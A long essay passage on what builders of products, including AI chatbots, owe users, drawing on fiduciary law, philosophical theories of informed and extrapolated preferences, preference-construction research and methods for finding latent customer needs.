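The nurturing music player would have to keep a record of what each user has listened to. Records like this led the American legal scholar Jack Balkin to argue, in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), that many online services should be *fiduciaries* of their users, owing them care as well as the loyalty that an agent owes a principal. He pointed out that doctors, lawyers and accountants already have such duties over what their clients tell them. His reason, as he restated it in an abstract reprinted in *Fiduciaries* (2020), was that people have become dependent on these businesses and vulnerable to them, which is very close to Goodin's reason.

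Balkin's duty is mostly not to use people's information against them. He thought the duty should depend on the service and the trust it invites, so Facebook need not owe its users what a paediatrician owes a patient. Others would extend the duty to product design. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) proposes prohibiting companies from designing digital tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. A company could obey that rule without trying to find out what those people would value.

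Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, comes closer to the wider duty. He argues that AI chatbots should be digital fiduciaries, which act in the user's best interests, protect private information and disclose conflicts of interest. In practice, the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy them. For instance, a chatbot advising on small-business loans would have to tell users if payday lenders funded its maker. Erickson's reason is that companies design chatbots to resemble attentive advisers, and so invite people to rely on them. To critics who say that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty, he replies that hammers and stoves don't invite this kind of reliance. If he is right, what builders owe depends on how they present themselves and their products, so an architect who promises to understand a family's way of life owes them more than a shop that sells them a hammer.

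Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, also argues that developers of AI assistants owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, whether or not anyone comes to harm. Legislators have tended to start from harm. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reported on a bill before the New Jersey Assembly that would require chatbot providers to ensure that using their products does not injure the user, and could make them liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. A provider could meet this demanding duty without knowing what any user values.

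Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that the comparison with doctors and lawyers works at all. In *Symposium*, an earlier summary of their argument, they point out that those professionals exercise specialized judgment for each client, whereas Facebook supplies access to a communications network. A doctor needs a patient's history to treat her, but Facebook can pass on people's messages without tracking them across the internet, so it collects that data in exchange for the service rather than to provide it. This seems a good objection to treating every builder as a fiduciary, but it applies less to architects and others who study a particular user's situation and then advise her.

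A fiduciary for users would have to find out what their interests are in order to serve them. Erickson stops well short of requiring it to deliver whatever serves those interests. His digital fiduciary might refuse a request for help with self-harm, but it could tell an adult about vaping and add a warning, because he wants it to be an adviser and not "a moral authority".

### Does a stronger desire make a stronger claim?

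Even if builders should find out what users would value, they may not owe users most where users care most. In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thought that the man's claim on strangers for help with the monument was still weaker than a claim for help in getting enough to eat, even if both kinds of help required the same sacrifice from them. He allowed that the man might have some claim, but denied that its strength must match the importance the man attaches to the project.

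Scanlon was less sure why this should be so. He thought people do judge the urgency of claims by an objective standard, meaning one not based solely on the preferences of those affected, but he found the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular. The example is persuasive even without a theory to explain it, but anyone who relies on it should admit that it lacks one.

The writer Matt Bruenig objects to the use of this passage in debates about welfare payments. He argues that the payments are the recipient's own income, not aid, so others have no more say over how she spends them than over how she spends her wages. Whether or not he is right about welfare, his objection helps show where Scanlon's point applies. A man who pays a stonemason for a monument is spending his own money, not asking for aid. Once the mason has taken the job, he owes the man a sound monument and may not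 deliver groceries of the same value on the ground that food is more urgent. But the mason doesn't have to work for half his usual fee just because the man badly wants the monument.

How much a user would value something is therefore a guide to what would serve her, but a poor measure of how much a builder must do to provide it. So a builder should try harder to find out whether a stove could poison a family than whether they would love it in green, even if they talk only about the color.

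### Objections to the wider duty

Competition for buyers might make any such duty unnecessary. If one company fails to understand its customers, another can win them over, as General Motors did in the 1920s. This works reasonably well where people can compare products, tell which is better and switch. Keinonen doubts that people always do this. Users of badly designed products often put in extra effort, pay for training or blame themselves, so the fact that they keep buying doesn't show that the product serves them. In the case Khan and Pozen describe, Facebook lacks the usual incentive to serve its users because its only paying customers are advertisers.

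Learning from the market also tends to burden the first buyers. Keinonen considers it exploitation to release an immature product to see how people react, though he allows that it may sometimes be tolerable, and several business writers recommend it. Ford lost little by learning from his eight models before the Model T, but the people who bought them may have lost more. A company treats its early buyers better if it tells them they are testing something, but in doing so it has begun to inquire into what they value.

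Another worry is that the duty has no limit. People's lives can always go better, so a conscientious builder might never finish asking questions and start building. The software designer Andy Matuschak (2023), in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, says he is "instinctively wary" of any ethics that creates strong obligations to act. Kant thought nobody can set exact limits on how much we should sacrifice for others, and concluded that the duty leaves room for doing more or less. Baron and Fahmy take this to mean that we need not do as much as we can. Even on the strictest reading they consider, where a person may pass up a chance to help only to act on another duty, nobody has to do the *most* good. But they add that someone who helps only when it is very easy has not really made other people's happiness an end. The job also limits what a builder owes. An architect might spend several evenings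 learning how a family lives, while a horse breeder might ask two questions about the road and none about the traveller's private life.

A duty to users could conflict with the loyalty that directors of a publicly traded company already owe its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argue that what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for its shareholders. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pozen quoted a Delaware court's statement that directors must, within their legal discretion, "treat stockholder welfare as the only end". Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that this discretion has limits. Directors must keep the company within the law, and they can be liable if they knowingly break it to raise profits. If the law gave companies duties to their users, directors would have to make sure the companies fulfilled them.

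Tuch seems right about duties that the law states clearly. But if a duty is vague, directors will have discretion over how to fulfil it, and Pozen expects them to use that discretion for shareholders. Tuch's reply also doesn't help users whose only protection is a moral duty. For them, the better answer is that investing in a company doesn't give shareholders a right to have it treat people in ways that would be wrong if the shareholders did it themselves. This answer assumes that the builder has the duty, so it can't help to prove it. Still, if a breeder who owns his stable ought to ask the traveller about the road, he still has that duty after selling shares in the stable.

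The most serious objection is that nobody gave the builder the authority to consider what the user would value. On a common view, people take on special duties voluntarily. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that by making a promise we voluntarily take on an obligation and give the other person a right. The breeder promised only a horse. Goodin answers that responsibilities can also come from another person's vulnerability, whether or not anyone agreed to them. That may show that the breeder has a responsibility, but it gives him no authority. A carmaker, for example, is responsible for protecting drivers from bad brakes but has no say in where they drive. Khan and Pozen add that in traditional fiduciary relationships, the client understands and approves the main terms, whereas surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't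 know that it collects data to classify their interests. Isaiah Berlin's warning about those who claim to know what others really want applies to a builder who, without such approval, acts on a theory of what people would value.

This objection defeats a general duty to deliver, but is much weaker against the other duties. A builder needs no authority to ask a question the user is free not to answer, or to mention an alternative she can turn down. He does need her permission to supply something other than what she asked for. She can give it by telling him to build whatever will get her to town soonest for $400, and their agreement then gives him a duty to deliver that. Makers of standard products have to decide for people they have never met. A carmaker, for example, can't ask every buyer what sort of brakes to fit, but has to fit some. This gives makers a strong reason to study those people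 first, though each buyer can still refuse the product.

The breeder can ask the traveller his two questions, and he may conclude from her answers that a car would suit her better. He has no cars to sell, so the most he could owe her is the name of someone who sells them. If she takes that advice, he loses the sale.

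## What does "what a person would value" mean?

If a breeder thinks a car would suit the traveller better than the horse she asked for, it isn't obvious what would make him right. She has never said she wants a car, and it can't be enough that he would want one in her place. Philosophers have argued over claims like this since Plato.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus envies orators because, like despots, they can have anyone they please put to death. Socrates replies that orators and despots do what they think best but almost nothing that they wish. People who take medicine on a doctor's orders, he says, wish for health, not the medicine, and merchants who go to sea wish for wealth, not the danger of the voyage. So a despot who kills someone for his own benefit, but will really be harmed by the killing, has not done what he wishes.

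Polus calls this answer monstrous, and he has a point. The medicine example shows only that people want many things for the sake of something else, as the traveller wants the horse to reach town. Plato goes further and says that people wish for what is really good for them, even when they are wrong about what that is. Anyone sure he knew what was good could then claim to know what everyone wished for. A builder needs an account that allows people to be mistaken about what they want, but doesn't let whoever feels wisest decide it for them.

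### Gin and petrol

Bernard Williams gave a more modest account in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams thought it much more natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and only thinks he has. There is also a case for saying that he does have a reason, since his wish for gin would explain why he drank it.

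This differs from Plato's view because the man's own desire for gin settles the question, and nobody has to decide what is good for him. Williams also thought that people can have reasons they don't know about, but only if the unknown fact bears fairly closely and immediately on what they do. Otherwise, we should say only that they *would* have a reason if they knew the fact. If the traveller's neighbour is selling a reliable car this week for the price of a horse, the traveller has a reason to look at it, even if she hasn't heard about it. But the fact that Ford would start selling the Model T in 1908 gave nobody a reason to put off buying a horse in 1900.

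Williams also thought that desires can change. Someone may stop wanting a thing after imagining more concretely what it would involve, and imagination can also create new desires. After an hour of talking about cars, the traveller might want one, and it could be hard to tell whether she had discovered a desire she already had or acquired a new one.

### Informed desires and ideal advisors

A false belief can affect what people want for its own sake as well as the means they choose. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Cases like Alfred's lend some support to defining what a person would value as whatever they would want if they knew the facts.

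Richard Brandt developed this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive the person repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. The traveller has to picture paying to feed a horse on days when it does no work, cold mornings in the stable, and standing beside a broken-down car in the rain, rather than just read about them once. If she still wants the horse, it is what she would value. Brandt counted only information available at the time, so his account doesn't require her to know what cars would do to the air of cities fifty years later.

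One difficulty is that a well-informed person may want things that would be useless to someone less informed. A traveller who knew everything about engines might be delighted with a car because she could mend it at the roadside. The actual traveller can't mend an engine and lives miles from anyone who can, so the car would be useless to her once it broke down.

Peter Railton proposed a way round this in 1986. He imagined giving a person complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, along with flawless reasoning about means and ends. He then asked what this improved person would want his actual self to want, if he were back in the actual self's position. Philosophers call the improved person an *ideal advisor*. An advisor who knew everything would not want more information for himself, but he would probably want his actual self to seek some.

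Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, which tourists often can't tell from how they feel, and milk would make him worse. His advisor, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to drink plenty of clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them and treats his tastes as evidence, but they don't decide the matter. Similarly, an advisor to the traveller would consider that she loves horses and can't mend an engine, and might tell her to buy a healthy trotter and use it until a mechanic opens in town.

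On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available. Lonnie-Plus, the advisor, knows these facts, but his opinion isn't what makes the fluids good. The breeder can therefore apply the theory by learning about his customer's road, her budget and what she enjoys, without having to imagine an all-knowing version of her. Railton also accepted that several options might be equally good for someone. If the customer's advisor would be just as happy for her to have a trotter as a light car, nothing in the theory counts against giving her the horse she asked for.

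### Endorsement and need

Knowing the facts doesn't stop people having desires they would rather be without. In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from *second-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. The traveller might want a faster horse mainly to overtake her neighbours, and be ashamed of that motive. A faster horse would then satisfy a desire she wishes she didn't have. Another traveller might be glad to have the same desire.

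Endorsement is more practical than ideal advice because people can report what they endorse. But it can rest on the same mistakes as any other attitude. The man with the petrol might wholeheartedly approve of his wish to drink what is in the bottle. Gary Watson also asked why a desire about a desire should have more authority than the desire it is about. Frankfurt later answered that the person must be wholehearted, meaning satisfied with the desire and not in conflict about it. This explains how the ashamed traveller differs from the proud one, but either could still be ignorant of the facts. Railton's account combines endorsement with ideal advice, since it is based on what a person would want herself to want if she knew the facts.

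The accounts so far start from what someone wants or would want, but David Wiggins's account of needs, like Keinonen's, starts from harm. In this sense, a person needs something if going without it will harm her, whatever else could realistically happen. If the traveller's child is often ill and the only doctor is in town, she needs a way to get there quickly. She doesn't need a car if a trolley or a neighbour's wagon would do. But what people need can change with their surroundings. If doctors and shops move to places that only cars can reach, a family may come to need one.

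People may also have no interest in what they need. Williams considered someone who needs medicine but consistently denies caring about his health. If his indifference isn't due to a false belief, and no amount of reflection would change his mind, Williams thought the man has no reason, in the sense tied to his own motives, to take the medicine. Williams added that we can seldom know all this about anyone, and that we usually suspect such a person must want to be well at some level.

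### Can one person compare very different lives?

David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected in the mid-1990s to accounts that rely on full information. To compare two ways of living, an advisor would need to know what each is like from the inside. A description may not convey that, so she would have to experience each life, or something very close to it. Sobel gave the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what other lives the wider society offers. An advisor who remembers those other lives can't experience the Amish person's life as he does, because not knowing about them is part of the experience. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but then she would have to judge every life from the outlook she happened to have when she remembered them.

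Rosati similarly argued that what a life is like depends partly on the character of the person living it, and that no one character would let a person appreciate both a devout life and an irreverent one as the people living them do. Any being that could do so would be so unlike the traveller that it's unclear why the traveller should care what it thinks.

Railton anticipated part of this worry, noting that people often know how a particular new belief would change someone's desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long series of such small changes might add up to full information if their order makes no difference, which Railton admitted was a big "if". Sobel's example suggests that the order does matter, because someone who learns about city life first will experience Amish life differently.

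The better reply, at least for builders, is that they rarely need full information. The objection is most damaging to a theory of what makes a whole life good. To compare a trotter with a car, the traveller needs to know only how each would serve her in the life she already has, and a neighbour who has owned both can tell her much of that.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem for even a modest theory. People can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and some of these experiences also change what people care about. Paul introduces the problem by imagining an offer to become a vampire, and her main example is becoming a parent. She also discusses cochlear implants, devices that let some deaf people perceive sound. A person who has never heard anything doesn't know enough about what hearing is like to decide how much she would value it, and once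 she can hear, she may value different things. So if an informed preference requires knowing what each option would be like, she may not have one before she chooses.

One answer is to ask people who have been through the change. Paul replied that their reports show how it looks to those it has already changed, and that treating those reports as decisive would leave out the chooser's own perspective. She suggested that people can instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Richard Pettigrew has argued for a more orthodox solution, in which people treat uncertainty about their future values much like other uncertainty and give some weight to both their current values and those they may come to have. He seems right to count other people's experience as evidence, but his approach can't determine how much weight the later self deserves. Few products pose this problem,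 though. A ride in a car was new to most people in 1900, but ten minutes in the passenger seat would have taught them a good deal, and they could still have gone back to using a horse.

### Wants that fit what people can get

Another objection is that people's desires may already result from what they couldn't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed these *adaptive preferences*. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and, without noticing that his preference has changed, decides they are sour. A traveller who has never been able to afford anything better might likewise say that her slow mare suits her perfectly. More information may not help, because she could know how fast a car goes and still not want one.

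But people also adjust to their circumstances for good reasons. Elster distinguished the fox's case from deliberately shaping one's own desires, which he thought compatible with freedom. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic recalls the Talmud's saying that a rich person is one "content with his portion". Elizabeth Barnes and other philosophers have objected when outsiders dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. If an outsider treats every contented answer as sour grapes, no answer people give can show him that he is wrong.

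The best reply to Elster is therefore to look for evidence in the particular case. Elster suggested that a preference formed by learning tends to last when circumstances change back, whereas one formed by adaptation tends to reverse. Suppose a friend leaves the traveller a car. Her earlier contentment was probably adaptive if she then never wants to see the mare again, but probably wasn't if she sells the car and keeps the mare. A builder can run a milder version of this test by offering the alternative at a price she can pay. The possibility that her preference is adaptive is a reason to make the offer, but it doesn't show what she would choose.

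### Did she want a car before she saw one?

All these accounts are about what someone *would* want, and it can be true that she would want something even if she has no view about it now. People who talk about latent preferences often make the stronger claim that the preference already existed and the product revealed it. Much psychological evidence counts against that claim.

Slovic, a psychologist, begins his 1995 review with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last insists that they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thought the research fitted the last umpire best. In one experiment, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered visitors to a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets such as these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

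| Bet | Chance to win | Chance to lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips | 9 chips gained |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips | 9 chips gained |

People chose the two bets about equally often. Later, when the experimenters asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards too little, whereas they pay more attention to the odds when choosing. Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money without playing either bet, because she will buy the long shot at her high price, swap it for the safe bet she prefers, and sell that back for less.

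The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result by controlling for thirteen possible flaws, including the chance that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found something similar with public policy. When they asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67 per cent chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

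Neither method clearly shows what people really prefer. Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences when they choose or answer, especially if the options are important, complex or unfamiliar, such as cars and homes. In *Constructive consumer choice processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) likewise argued that consumers often lack well-defined preferences and construct them in ways that depend on the task. A user's answer may therefore depend a good deal on how the builder asked the question.

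Still, people seem to bring some fairly stable preferences to a choice. Researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. *The Elasticity of Preferences* reports that people's views of what mattered in a choice shifted to support the option they were coming to favour. When the same people returned six to eight weeks later, those views had gone back to near their original levels, though they shifted again during the second choice.

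In 2008 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* that the constructive view had gone too far. He thought much of the evidence for it reflects people's trouble in judging absolute amounts. People can't easily tell what a feature is worth by itself, so they rely on whatever comparison is in front of them. He held that they also have *inherent preferences*, which can lie dormant until the right product appears. In a reply to his critics, *Regarding inherent preferences*, he wrote that how much someone will like liquorice, chilli peppers or a Nintendo Wii is largely determined before they first try it, though the context can mask it. He allowed that such a preference may change while dormant.

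Bettman, Luce and Payne replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that constructed preferences can be stable. Two people who construct a preference in the same way from the same materials may well get the same result, and so may one person on two occasions. They also argued that construction can affect how much people enjoy a product, as well as what they predict about it, so even a user's delight doesn't prove that the preference existed all along. They found Simonson's idea of an inherent preference unclear, and thought it more useful to study the conditions that make preferences stable.

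*The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008), a third contribution to the debate, seems closest to the truth. It suggested that people have lasting dispositions towards general qualities such as comfort, pleasure and speed, but not towards particular products they have never encountered. A player may want lifelike games without having any preference for the Wii's motion-sensitive remote. A traveller in 1900 may have cared about speed for years, but she would have formed her preference between two makes of car at the dealer's. The Segway fits this account too, since wanting quick, easy short trips didn't amount to a hidden wish for Kamen's machine.

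Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is hard to test whether an inherent preference or the setting produced a given choice. They ask whether Simonson's own sudden liking for a pillow came from a dormant preference or from something about the shop. Builders should therefore be careful with hindsight, since they can claim that anything that sells met a preference people already had. A claim about latent preferences is more credible if the builder says beforehand who will like the product and why, and then lets them try it.

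### Serving ants

A user may be unable to ask for what would help because they have no concept of it. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter about instructing AI systems far more intelligent than people, illustrates this with fictional memoirs of humans who serve ants. The humans do what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts, such as building bridges for the colonies and spearing anteaters. When the ants start dying in large numbers for no reason the humans can see, the humans keep building bridges because they have never been free to study disease.

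In a later memoir, the humans have identified a fungus that is killing the ant colonies. But they are allowed to take only actions that the ants could recognize, such as steering an infected ant away from its nest. They can't use an antifungal because no ant could understand it, and many colonies collapse. In another version, the humans are allowed only to give the ants information, which helps them find food but doesn't help with infectious disease.

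The restriction can protect the ants. Conitzer also imagines humans with more freedom, who enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm them to kill and release them beside the colonies. The ants would hate this if they could understand it. But the restriction also denies the ants the antifungal, and a builder who offers people only what they can already describe may cause a similar loss. A patient in 1900 could ask a doctor to stop an infection from spreading but couldn't ask for penicillin, because nobody had discovered it yet.

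Conitzer's last memoir goes to the other extreme. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what ants would want if they understood what humans do, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand such a journey would no longer be ants as we know them. This is an extreme form of Rosati's worry about the ideal advisor.

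The antifungal and the spaceship seem to me very different cases. Ants' behaviour shows that they avoid death and tend their colony, so the antifungal serves an end they already have by means they can't understand. A user who lacks the idea of a remedy can therefore still provide the standard for judging it. With the spaceship, the Council has to invent the end as well as the means, because nothing in an ant's life corresponds to a wish to watch other colonies age quickly. The traveller is much better placed than the ants, since she could tell whether a car got her to town without knowing how its engine worked, and somebody could explain the rest to her in an afternoon.

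### Extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed probably the most ambitious theory of this kind. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* introduces it with an example. A friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator, but there is only lemonade. You imagine what he would want if he knew what you know about the refrigerator, and bring him the lemonade.

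Yudkowsky extends this reasoning by asking what people would want if they knew more, could consider more arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. For instance, someone who wants revenge on a rival family might stop wanting it after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Yudkowsky's theory is about what is right, while the part of Railton's theory described here uses an advisor to explain what is good for a particular person. Arbital lists ideal advisor theories among the closest predecessors of Yudkowsky's theory.

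The theory inherits their difficulties and adds others. Someone has to decide which arguments persuade by being good and which would merely "hack" a person's brain, because the extrapolation must include only the first kind. Someone must also decide which part of a divided self should gain the extra self-control. Arbital acknowledges both problems, and also that nobody can carry out the whole extrapolation, so people will remain uncertain about the result. These problems don't count against fetching the lemonade, because that inference changes only one belief and your friend can hand the glass back if he wanted the juice for a cake.

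### An ordinary lamp

Most products are closer to the lemonade than to the spaceship. Suppose the traveller asks a lamp maker for his cheapest buggy lamp, to light her way home on winter evenings, and he knows that it blows out whenever the horse trots. She wouldn't want the lamp if she knew this, and an ideal advisor wouldn't want her to buy it. She wouldn't endorse the purchase on reflection, and she might be injured driving without a light. Philosophers who disagree about almost everything else here would agree that this lamp isn't what she would value.

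The theories would also agree that the lamp should be brass rather than black if she likes brass, since no fact about lamps overrides her preference and having it won't harm her. The lamp maker may think black is more tasteful, but his taste isn't evidence of what is good for her under any of these theories. The theories start to disagree over things that could change how she lives or what she cares about, as a car might. She can test the lamp, though, by driving home with it one dark evening and seeing whether it stays lit.

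## How do designers find needs that people do not state?

A lamp maker who already knows that his cheapest lamp goes out when the horse trots can simply tell the customer. It is harder to help with a need that the customer has never mentioned and the builder has never noticed. Designers and marketing scholars have worked on this problem since the 1980s, and their methods are better developed than the evidence about how well those methods work.

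Kano, Seraku and colleagues (1984), in *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality*, argued that users' satisfaction with a product is distinct from its performance and need not rise and fall with it. They tested this by surveying Japanese consumers about television sets and table clocks. Bruggeman, Ciliotta Chehade and Ciuccarelli (2023), in *Expanding User Need Finding through Abductive Reasoning*, credit this theory with making latent needs central to research on innovation.

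The usual definition of "latent need" came out of a dispute about listening to customers. In 1996 the business scholars Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower concluded that leading firms lose their position "because they listen too carefully to their customers". Slater and Narver (1998), in *Customer-led and market-oriented*, replied that this confused two kinds of firm. A customer-led firm satisfies the needs its customers express, while a market-oriented firm also tries to understand their latent needs. Slater, Narver and a colleague later defined a latent need as one the customer is unaware of. Narver, Slater and MacLachlan (2000) give the electronic spreadsheet as an example in *Total Market Orientation, Business Performance, and Innovation*. Until VisiCalc appeared, most financial analysts were content to update their figures with pencil, paper and a calculator.

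But people also keep quiet about needs they know they have. The traveller knows that her mare tires, but she wouldn't complain about it to a horse breeder. Griffin and Hauser (1991) wrote in *The Voice of the Customer* that customers usually leave out such needs because they don't think anyone could realistically meet them. Customers also leave out what they take for granted, such as a buggy's wheels staying on.

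### Kano's paired questions

Kano's questionnaire is designed to bring out what people take for granted, along with what would pleasantly surprise them. It asks how the user would feel if the product had a certain feature, and then how she would feel if it didn't. In the version that Berger, Blauth, Boger and colleagues (1993), in *Kano's Methods for Understanding Customer-defined Quality*, describe, she can answer each question in five ways: she likes it that way, it must be that way, she is neutral, she can live with it, or she dislikes it. The pair of answers determines how the builder classifies the feature:

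| With the feature | Without the feature | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | Dislike | *One-dimensional*: the more the better | Good fuel economy |
| Like | Any of the three middle answers | *Attractive*: pleasing, but not missed | A radio antenna that retracts by itself |
| Any of the three middle answers | Dislike | *Must-be*: noticed only when it fails | Good brakes |

Suppose the lamp maker asks the traveller how she would feel if her lamp stayed lit at a trot, and how she would feel if it blew out. She answers "it must be that way" to the first question and "I dislike it" to the second. Staying lit is therefore a must-be feature, and she never mentioned it because she assumed every lamp did. She might like a lamp that lit itself at dusk and be neutral about one that didn't, which would make self-lighting an attractive feature. If she gave middle answers to both questions,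 she would be indifferent to it.

A builder normally asks many people these questions and uses the most common class, which can hide a good deal of disagreement. In a sample tally that Berger and colleagues published, one feature counts as a must-be even though 14 of the 23 customers gave answers that put it in other classes. They suggest that a close result may mean the builder is dealing with two different groups of customers.

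Most people have no feeling about a car having brakes but would dislike their absence, yet an article in the market-research magazine Quirk's calls this pair of answers nonsensical. Chapman and Callegaro (2022) make a better objection in *Kano Analysis*, that the five answers don't exclude one another. A person can like a faster charging cable, expect it and be able to tolerate it at the same time. They surveyed 10,638 people about features of their next phone, and in one version asked the same question twice, a few seconds apart. Only 39 per cent of those who first answered "I expect it" did so again, and slightly more switched to "I like it", which can move a feature out of the must-be class.

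This was a severe test, because the question concerned a phone that recharges itself from light and motion, which hardly anyone could expect. Judging by the percentages, only about 74 people first answered "I expect it", and 91 per cent of those who first answered "I like it" gave the same answer again. Still, Chapman and Callegaro have good reason to recommend asking about each feeling separately and to distrust classifications based on fewer than 200 people.

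Even a perfect version of the questionnaire couldn't discover a need, because somebody has to draw up the list of features first.

### Watching people at work

Builders can find unstated needs by watching people use what they already have. Narver and colleagues also recommend going through complaints, returned goods and warranty claims. A builder who rode to town with the traveller for a few weeks might notice that she rests the mare halfway, carries a bag of oats, saves all her errands for one day and stays at home when the river road is muddy. She has done these things for so long that she wouldn't think to mention them. They are workarounds, and each is a sign that something about the trip is hard for her.

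A builder can't learn why a horse owner saves up her errands just by watching her. She may want to spare her mare, or she may like spending a whole day in town. The builder also can't watch the trips she no longer makes.

Bruggeman and colleagues use shoes to show why unstated needs are hard to identify. People spend time getting their shoes on, and some save time by slipping them on with the laces already tied. A designer could infer from the same observations either that people need shoes without laces or that they need laces that are quicker to fasten. Bruggeman and colleagues conclude that designers cannot deduce a latent need and have to conjecture it, as the best explanation of what several methods find. They describe the older methods as deductions that guarantee their conclusions, which is too generous, because what some people do with their shoes doesn't guarantee what others need.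 But they are right that the need is a conjecture, so the builder should check it with the people it is about.

### An interview about a faster horse

An interviewer can ask about what an observer has to guess. Griffin and Hauser define a customer need as a description, in the customer's own words, of the benefit she wants, rather than a solution or a measurement. For example, Hewlett-Packard's customers wanted clearer graphics from their printers. If the company had treated this as a demand for more dots per inch, it would have missed the cheaper method it found, rearranging the dots. In a typical interview, the customer spends about an hour picturing herself using the product, and the interviewer keeps probing until nothing new comes up.

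Verraes (2014), in *The Henry Ford Fallacy*, thinks that if Ford had asked people what problem they had, and kept asking, they would have said they wanted to get places faster, more cheaply, more comfortably and with less fuss.

Suppose a carriage maker interviews the traveller, who says she wants a faster horse. He asks her to describe her last trip to town instead of asking how fast the horse should be. She says it took an hour and a half each way, and she had to leave before the bank reopened after lunch. He asks why she couldn't have stayed, and she says she wanted to be home before her children got back from school. Then he asks when she last wished for a faster horse. She says it was in January, when her son had a fever and it took her half the night to fetch the doctor.

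Her request turns out to have two purposes. She needs to save about an hour to finish her errands within a school day, and a faster horse, a lighter buggy or a car might each do that. She also wants to be able to reach the doctor at night, and a telephone might be better for that. The carriage maker then checks his understanding by telling her that she needs to get to town and back within a school day in any weather. She says she doesn't want to travel in snow, so he avoids designing a closed carriage she would never use.

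Interviewers call this kind of questioning *laddering*, because each "why" climbs from the thing a person asked for towards her reasons. Engineers at Toyota made repeated whys famous as a way to trace a machine fault to its cause. A person's reasons are less orderly and branch, as the traveller's do. After a few more questions, she would have said that she wanted her family to be well, which is true but doesn't help the maker design a carriage. Someone who has run out of reasons may also make one up because the interviewer seems to expect it, like the people in Ford's memoir who think they must say something. The carriage maker reduces that risk by asking what happened on a particular day in January. He should stop asking why when the answers no longer help him choose what to make or recommend.

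### How many interviews are enough?

Griffin and Hauser tried to find out how many people a builder has to interview. They talked to 30 potential customers for picnic baskets, coolers and other products for carrying food, and seven analysts read the transcripts. The analysts found 220 separate needs, 38 of which came from only one customer each. Griffin and Hauser then put the interviews in 70,000 random orders and calculated that 20 interviews would, on average, have revealed over 90 per cent of the 220.

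That leaves the needs that none of the 30 mentioned. To estimate these, they assumed that each need has its own probability, *p*, of coming up in any one interview. The chance that at least one of *n* customers mentions it is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A need with a 16 per cent chance of coming up in any one interview, about the average in this study, is almost certain to come up at least once in 30 interviews. A need with a 2 per cent chance will come up only 45 per cent of the time. Griffin and Hauser fitted a range of such probabilities to their data and estimated that the 30 interviews had uncovered about 90 per cent of the needs. The same model gives about 84 per cent for 20 interviews. Their well-known rule of thumb, that 20 to 30 interviews uncover 90 to 95 per cent of needs, therefore slightly overstates the share found for picnic baskets, although a second study, of office equipment,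 produced higher figures.

In the office-equipment study, a one-hour interview uncovered 33 per cent of the needs on average and two interviews uncovered 51 per cent. A two-hour focus group uncovered 50 per cent, so talking in a group did not seem to help people think of more needs. In the picnic-basket study, the average analyst who read the transcripts spotted only 54 per cent of the needs. The engineers who would use the results were among the best at this, and an expert in this kind of research was among the worst. Griffin and Hauser suspect that experts have fixed ideas of what a need looks like.

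All these percentages refer to needs that a customer could put into words. If nobody can voice a need, *p* is zero, and no number of interviews will uncover it. Interviews can still uncover needs that only a few people voice, and those can be the valuable ones. Griffin and Hauser give the example of Attack, a concentrated detergent that the Japanese company Kao developed for homes and shops with little storage space. They say most customers agree that such a need is important once somebody points it out.

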